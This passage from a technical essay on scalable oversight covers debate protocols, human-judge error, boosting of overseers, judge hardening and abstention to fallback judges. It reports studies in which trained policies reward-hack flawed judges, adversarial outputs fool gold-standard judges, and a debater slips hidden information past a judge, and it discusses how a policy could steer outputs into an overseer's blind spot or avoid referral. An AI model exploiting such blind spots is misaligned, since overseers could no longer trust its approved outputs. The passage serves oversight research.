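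The measure, called fractional block sensitivity and written ρ, is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. It is n for a claim that needs all n of its parts to be true. Bob wins at once if he shows that Alice's argument exceeds an agreed limit on ρ. Otherwise he picks a part for Alice to break down further, and after d levels the human judges the last piece.

A single run catches a lying Alice with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With three levels, 99 parts at each level and ρ = 4, an exhaustive check would take about 970,000 human answers, but 190 runs catch her 95% of the time. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only ask the human questions and can't see how the human reaches the answers.

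Here too, the human's answer defines the truth at the bottom level. If the human erred 1% of the time, an Alice who always tells the truth would lose about 1% of runs, which gives her an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 190. A lying Alice might lose only 1.6% of them, so counting losses would hardly distinguish the two.

Alice can avoid these losses by giving the answers she expects the human to give, including the wrong ones. A low ρ means that a few wrong answers seldom change the conclusion, so she could usually still defend the right one. But the training would reward her for repeating the human's errors in her answers to the sub-questions.

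*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for a human who makes mistakes. In its protocol, a person checks one piece of a claim at a time and rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. Adding checks makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but it also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected by mistake. If the person gets each check right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, a true claim passes five checks 95% of the time but passes 100 checks only 37% of the time.

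The guarantee against false claims needs a limit on the person's errors that holds after every possible dialogue, because the AI's answers can steer what the person asks next. Choosing at random what to check can limit the steering. But an average failure rate of 1% isn't enough, because a dialogue could still lead to a question that the person usually gets wrong.

Other models treat human error as random noise. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines a debate model in which every answer is an independent draw, even when the same question is repeated. Allowing for this noise means accepting small inaccuracies from the debaters. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can use this tolerance to slip the judge information about an unrelated matter and still win.

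### Mistakes that people share

Human reviewers don't start out neutral, and they often know that the AI is usually right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which participants knew that the model was usually but not always correct. In the main experiment, participants researched the model's answers online, and half of them also received research guidance that the model had written. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong.

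The 2025 preprint by Recchia and colleagues describes the other experiment in more detail. The experiment had 192 participants and used questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants discussed each question with the model, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. These arguments gave no overall advantage, but they improved accuracy on questions the model had got wrong.

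Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy works while people know things the model doesn't. As models improve, a reviewer who defers this way approves nearly everything, and their error rate approaches the model's.

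Reviewers always approve a policy's answers to questions on which they defer. Splitting a claim into parts won't help if reviewers defer on most of the parts, because all their mistakes then favour the policy. Recchia and colleagues tested only simple methods, though, and say that little can be learned from their results about scalable oversight in general.

Debate did better in Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The study asked people about scientific developments on which about half of them held a false general belief. Reading a debate between two AI systems raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, still only modestly better than a coin flip. With a single AI adviser that argued for one assigned answer, accuracy didn't change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). Because people started below chance on the debated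 questions, a majority vote taken before the debate could have been even less accurate than their individual answers.

Panels of human judges were more accurate when each vote was weighted by the judge's confidence, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of language models did not gain significant accuracy. When most members were copies of one model with the same false belief, majority voting preserved the error, and seven judges did no better than three.

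Discussion could even favour wrong answers. In panels of three identical models, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18%. Mixing different models and personas reversed this pattern. The reversal was clear in panels of seven, but in panels of three it could have been due to chance.

The debaters in these experiments argued for assigned answers and were not trained to exploit the judges. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Voudouris and colleagues that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Their own experiments measure how judges do on average, but a debater that had learned to steer towards a false belief the judges share might do much more damage.

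## Training overseers on their failures, and letting them abstain

Voting, splitting and debate all use the overseer as it is. The proof of the hard-core lemma suggests improving it by collecting the inputs that current overseers get wrong, training a new overseer that beats chance on them, adding it to a committee, and repeating. This is boosting, and its link to hard-core sets has helped machine learning as well as complexity theory. In *Boosting and Hard-Core Set Construction*, Klivans and Servedio (2003) used Impagliazzo's techniques to speed up an existing algorithm for learning logical formulas.

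### One round of repair

The overseer in the running example gives 12,000 wrong verdicts in a batch of one million. Suppose a developer knows which ones they are and gives each of those outputs a weight of 1. The developer then divides a total weight of 12,000 equally among the 988,000 outputs that the overseer judged correctly, or about 0.012 each. Under these weights the overseer is right exactly half the time, and training a copy of it would gain nothing.

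Next, the developer trains a second overseer that is right on 55% of each group. It is right on 6,600 of the 12,000 outputs the first overseer gets wrong, but it is wrong on about 445,000 of the others, so it can't replace the first overseer and its vote should count for much less. If the overseers' errors are independent given the truth, the best weight for each vote is the logarithm of that overseer's odds of being right. Those odds are about 82 to 1 for the first overseer and 1.2 to 1 for the second, so about 22 overseers like the second would all have to agree to overrule the first.

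Before training a third overseer, the developer adds about 22% to the weight of every output the second got wrong. The second overseer is now also right on exactly half of the total weight, so a third must differ from both to beat chance.

Unlike repeated calls, this procedure needs true answers for the hard outputs and a new overseer that does meaningfully better than chance on them.

### When the repair stalls

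The second requirement fails when a hard core remains, because no overseer within s′ is right on more than 55% of it. Before that point, the developer can remove at most 2,000 of the original 12,000 errors per million, because any committee that fits within s must still make at least 10,000.

Gopalan and colleagues prove an equation that a developer could use to track progress. Give each member of a committee a vote of some weight, and let the score on an output be the weight of the correct votes minus the weight of the wrong ones. Then for any choice of weights,

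density of the hard core ≤ average of max(0, 1 − score) + ε × (total weight of the votes),

where ε is a small allowance for the overseers' remaining edge, about 0.2% in the running example. The best choice of weights makes the two sides equal. A single overseer with a vote of weight 1 scores 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, so an error rate of 1.2% limits the hard core to 2.6% of D. If a committee with a total weight of 2 brought the average down to 1%, the limit would be 1.4%, and the developer would know that no hard core of density 2% exists.

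If the limit stops falling, there may be a hard core, or training may have failed to find a good overseer that exists. Casacuberta and colleagues point out in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* that a function can be easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples. For example, a short program with a secret key built in can produce answers that look random to any efficient training method that lacks the key. The lemma counts that program as an overseer, but no feasible amount of retraining would find it.

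### What the labels cost

An expert who rechecks random verdicts needs about 83 labels to find one error, so collecting 1,000 errors takes about 83,000 labels. If the overseer's errors vary from call to call, rechecking cases where its calls disagree could reduce this to about two labels per error, but it doesn't help with errors that the overseer repeats every time.

The expert must also be very accurate. An expert who errs on 1% of outputs would wrongly mark about 820 correct verdicts as errors while finding the 1,000 real ones. Almost half of the collection would be the expert's mistakes, and the new overseer would learn to repeat them.

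Boosting can make this worse. According to Blanc and colleagues, researchers have known for decades that AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, performs poorly when some labels are wrong, probably because it can concentrate weight on a few examples. Smooth boosting, which all the known proofs of the lemma use, limits how much weight any example can receive.

Smoothness also increases the number of labels needed. In 2024, Blanc and colleagues constructed a family of tasks for which m labelled examples are enough to train an overseer with an edge of γ on any dense distribution. Reaching 99% accuracy on those tasks takes m/γ² examples, up to logarithmic factors, even with unlimited computation. Existing smooth boosting methods already match this bound, so no method can use substantially fewer examples in general.

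If γ is 5%, the factor is 400. If 1,000 labels are enough to train one weak overseer, a strong one may need 400,000. At half an hour of expert time per label, that is 200,000 hours, or about a hundred working years. If γ is 25%, the factor is only 16, and the labeling would take about four working years. So a single training method that finds a large edge can save more expert time than many rounds with a small one.

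Fewer labels can be enough if m examples suffice on every distribution, including those that concentrate on a few inputs. The number of labels is then proportional to m/γ, or 20,000 in the same example, but the method that achieves this takes an impractical amount of computation. The result for smooth boosting is also a worst-case result, and a particular oversight task may need far fewer labels.

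Which examples a developer labels can matter more than how many. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes *When Self-Belief Misleads*, in which a policy trained on its own majority answers. True labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. In another case from the survey, repairing the 18 worst sets of programming tests removed about half of the wrongly approved programs. An audit of 16 programs per task was enough to predict where those tests would fail. Targeting works when a developer can recognize where errors cluster, which may not be possible with a hard-core set.

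### Retraining judges on discovered mistakes

Judge hardening is the closest thing in practice to one round of boosting. Developers search for inputs that a judge wrongly approves, then retrain the judge to reject them. The survey reports such an experiment from *AdvJudge-Zero*, by Li, Wu and Liu. Across ten reinforcement-learning runs, hardening reduced the average number of false approvals from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, presumably because the collapsed runs accounted for most of the original total. Hardening also prevented all eight collapses that false approvals had caused on two datasets.

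A new search still found inputs that the hardened judges approved 8.75–31% of the time. Whether a policy would exploit these inputs depends on how often the judges approve its ordinary work. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, judges accepted about 20% of all answers to the hard problems. At that rate, training would make a trick that worked 8.75% of the time less common, while one that worked 31% of the time could become more common if the policy produced it often enough.

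Lightly retraining the same judge removed most of the damage in the first round, so those errors weren't part of a hard-core set for judges of that size. The remaining errors might not be part of one either, since a second round could remove them too. The experiment tested only one policy with one judge, and Gupta and Joshi count just seven studies that test any defence against exploitable false approvals during reinforcement learning.

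The order of repairs also matters. Lyu and colleagues simulated a patch by using a rule to block one of the judge's known flaws throughout training. In two runs, they blocked the flaw that the judge accepted most often, and the policy still exploited the same flaw first as before. In two others, they blocked the flaw that the policy had exploited first. Exploitation then began 10 and 20 steps later, in runs of 300 steps, with a different flaw. Developers who can make only a few repairs should start with the flaws with the highest exposure, but even those repairs may delay exploitation only briefly if other flaws remain.

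A more basic problem is where the correct labels come from. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained judges to imitate a stronger "gold-standard" judge, then trained policies against them. Policies trained against judges that reason before their verdict scored very well with the gold-standard judge, but they did so by learning to write adversarial outputs that fooled both judges. Gupta and Joshi report that these outputs won 89.6% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark. The gold-standard judge would have labeled such outputs as good, so retraining on its labels would have preserved the error.

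The same experiments suggest that training on verdicts alone may not be enough. The reasoning judges were effective only if their training included the gold-standard judge's reasoning as well as its verdicts. An expert who has to write out reasons can label fewer outputs per day, which adds to the cost.

If fixing one flaw in the judge leads the policy to another, developers could keep retraining the judge while the policy trains. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains the two together. When the task was writing grant proposals, the share of outputs that fooled the judge kept rising and falling, although the policy repeatedly recovered from its drops in performance. Larger judges consistently gave better rewards, and on some tasks the judge had to be much larger than the policy to match training with verifiable answers. This is discouraging for anyone who needs a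 weak overseer to supervise a strong policy.

### Occasional checks by a trusted judge

Developers could leave the flawed overseer alone and use a better judge for part of the training. Egashira and colleagues tested this on their arithmetic task by replacing the flawed checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. The result depended on how much damage the flaw did:

- Some flaws had made the policy's accuracy level off too early. One perfect step in every ten was enough to let it keep improving, though more slowly than with a perfect checker throughout.
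- Other flaws had made accuracy collapse. One perfect step in ten only slowed the collapse slightly, while one in two prevented it.

In a full run of 128,000 answers, the trusted judge would have to check 12,800 at the lower frequency and 64,000 at the higher one. A program can check that many arithmetic answers, but a panel of experts couldn't.

In most cases the policy kept the behaviour that fooled the flawed checker and learned to combine it with correct work. The flawed checker then approved everything, so the policy learned nothing from the steps it scored and learned only from the steps scored by the perfect checker. Training succeeded, but the flawed checker could no longer distinguish this policy's good outputs from its bad ones. A developer who planned to use that checker as a monitor after training would need a different one.

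### Using forecasts to find the hard core

If a developer can't remove the blind spot, it would help to know where it is. An overseer that gives a probability instead of a yes or no can sometimes show this without knowing which outputs are good. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* uses forecasts to build a hard-core measure. Among outputs with the same forecast, the measure gives full weight to the less common kind, good or bad, and the same total weight to the other kind. If p is the forecast probability that an output is good, the share of outputs with that forecast in the hard core is therefore twice the smaller of p and 1 − p.

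| Forecast that an output is good | Share of such outputs in the hard core |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 60% or 40% | 80% |
| 80% or 20% | 40% |
| 90% or 10% | 20% |
| 99% or 1% | 2% |

Outputs with a forecast of 50% all belong to the hard core, so we can place them there without knowing the truth about each one. At 99%, only a few outputs belong, and we need to know the truth to identify them.

Two overseers with the same 1% failure rate can therefore differ in how well their forecasts locate the hard core. If an overseer forecasts 50% on 2% of outputs and is certain and correct about the rest, the 50% forecasts mark the hard core exactly. Forecasts don't help locate it when the overseer can only forecast 99% for every output, as in the earlier example of randomly placed bad outputs. Forecasts can also reveal errors that repeated calls don't, since an overseer that gives the same wrong verdict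 ten times may still assign it a probability near one half.

A forecast near 50% doesn't by itself show that an output is hard to judge. An overseer that has learned nothing could forecast 50% every time, and its forecasts would be calibrated if half the outputs were good. The forecasts must therefore also be right on average over every group of outputs that an overseer within the budget can pick out, a condition called multiaccuracy. If no test within the budget can find a group where the forecasts are wrong on average, no overseer within the budget can do much better than the forecasts.

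Neither condition is enough alone. Casacuberta and colleagues construct a multiaccurate forecast that is useless for judging outputs, even though some overseer in the class is right at least 75% of the time. Multiaccuracy alone guarantees a hard core of density only δ. With both conditions, rounding the forecast to yes or no gives a verdict about as accurate as that of the best overseer in the class. Under the same two conditions, a weighted form of multiaccuracy raises the density to 2δ.

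The earlier result that sorts inputs into groups, each with its own hard-core set, needs a stronger condition called multicalibration. The forecast must be right for each group separately at each level of the forecast. The number of calls to overseers then grows as 1/(γ¹²δ⁶), compared with 1/(γ²δ²) for the weaker pair of conditions. Casacuberta and colleagues first gave the lower figure for both, then corrected the one for multicalibration. In the running example, ignoring constant factors, multicalibration takes about 4 × 10²⁷ calls, compared with the four million mentioned earlier.

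Even four million is about 2,000 times the size of the committee in the lemma's proof, so a forecast with this guarantee may take much more computation than the budget s allows. These figures are upper limits, though, and Casacuberta and colleagues note that standard software for regression and calibration can produce forecasts that approximately meet the weaker conditions.

### Passing the hard cases on

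An overseer that can recognize H can abstain on outputs in H and refer them to a fallback judge. In the running example, it would refer 20,000 outputs per million, which contain between 9,000 and 11,000 of its 12,000 errors. If the fallback judge is always right, abstaining on this 2% of outputs removes between 75% and 92% of the errors, whereas abstaining on a random 2% would remove only 2%.

The overseer doesn't have to detect H perfectly. Suppose it refers 80% of H to the fallback judge, along with 1% of everything else by mistake. The judge then receives 25,800 outputs, and the error count still falls by at least 60% if the errors are spread evenly over H.

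But the fallback judge has to be much better than the overseer. By the earlier argument, recognizing H and judging its outputs with more than 65% accuracy takes more than the budget s. At 65%, the fallback judge would make 7,000 errors in H. With up to 3,000 more outside H, the total could still be 10,000. In the example where readers spend one minute on each output, s was about 30 hours per output. If most of that went into judging, 20,000 referrals would take about 600,000 hours.

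These figures hold only while 2% of the policy's outputs lie in H. If H contains some answers to every question, a policy could move all its outputs there, and referrals would rise from 20,000 to one million.

A reliable fallback judge removes most of the incentive to do this, because bad outputs in H no longer win approval. The incentive returns if the fallback judge can't keep up. Suppose it can review 20,000 outputs, and the policy sends it 500,000. It reviews 4% of them, and the result depends on what happens to the rest:

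- If the system approves unreviewed outputs, H wins approval about 98% of the time, even though half the outputs there are bad. It then attracts a policy almost as strongly as the region of guaranteed approval considered earlier.
- If the system rejects them, the policy has good reason to leave H, but it may also give up on good work there. Llama did this when it stopped answering questions about the capitals of former states.

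Rejection is the safer default during training. Developers can also watch for shifts in the policy's outputs without labels by tracking the referral rate. In a sample of 10,000 independent outputs, they should expect about 200 referrals, with a standard deviation of about 14. A count of 250 would be strong evidence of a shift.

This alarm won't detect a policy that learns to avoid referral. If referred outputs are usually rejected, training favours bad outputs that the overseer confidently approves. The forecast's calibration on D doesn't rule these out once the policy's outputs no longer follow D. The fallback judge would also need to review a random sample of confident approvals from the policy's latest outputs. If 0.3% of confident approvals are normally wrong, 1,000 reviews should find about three errors. Thirty errors would show that the policy had found a blind spot the forecasts don't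 identify.
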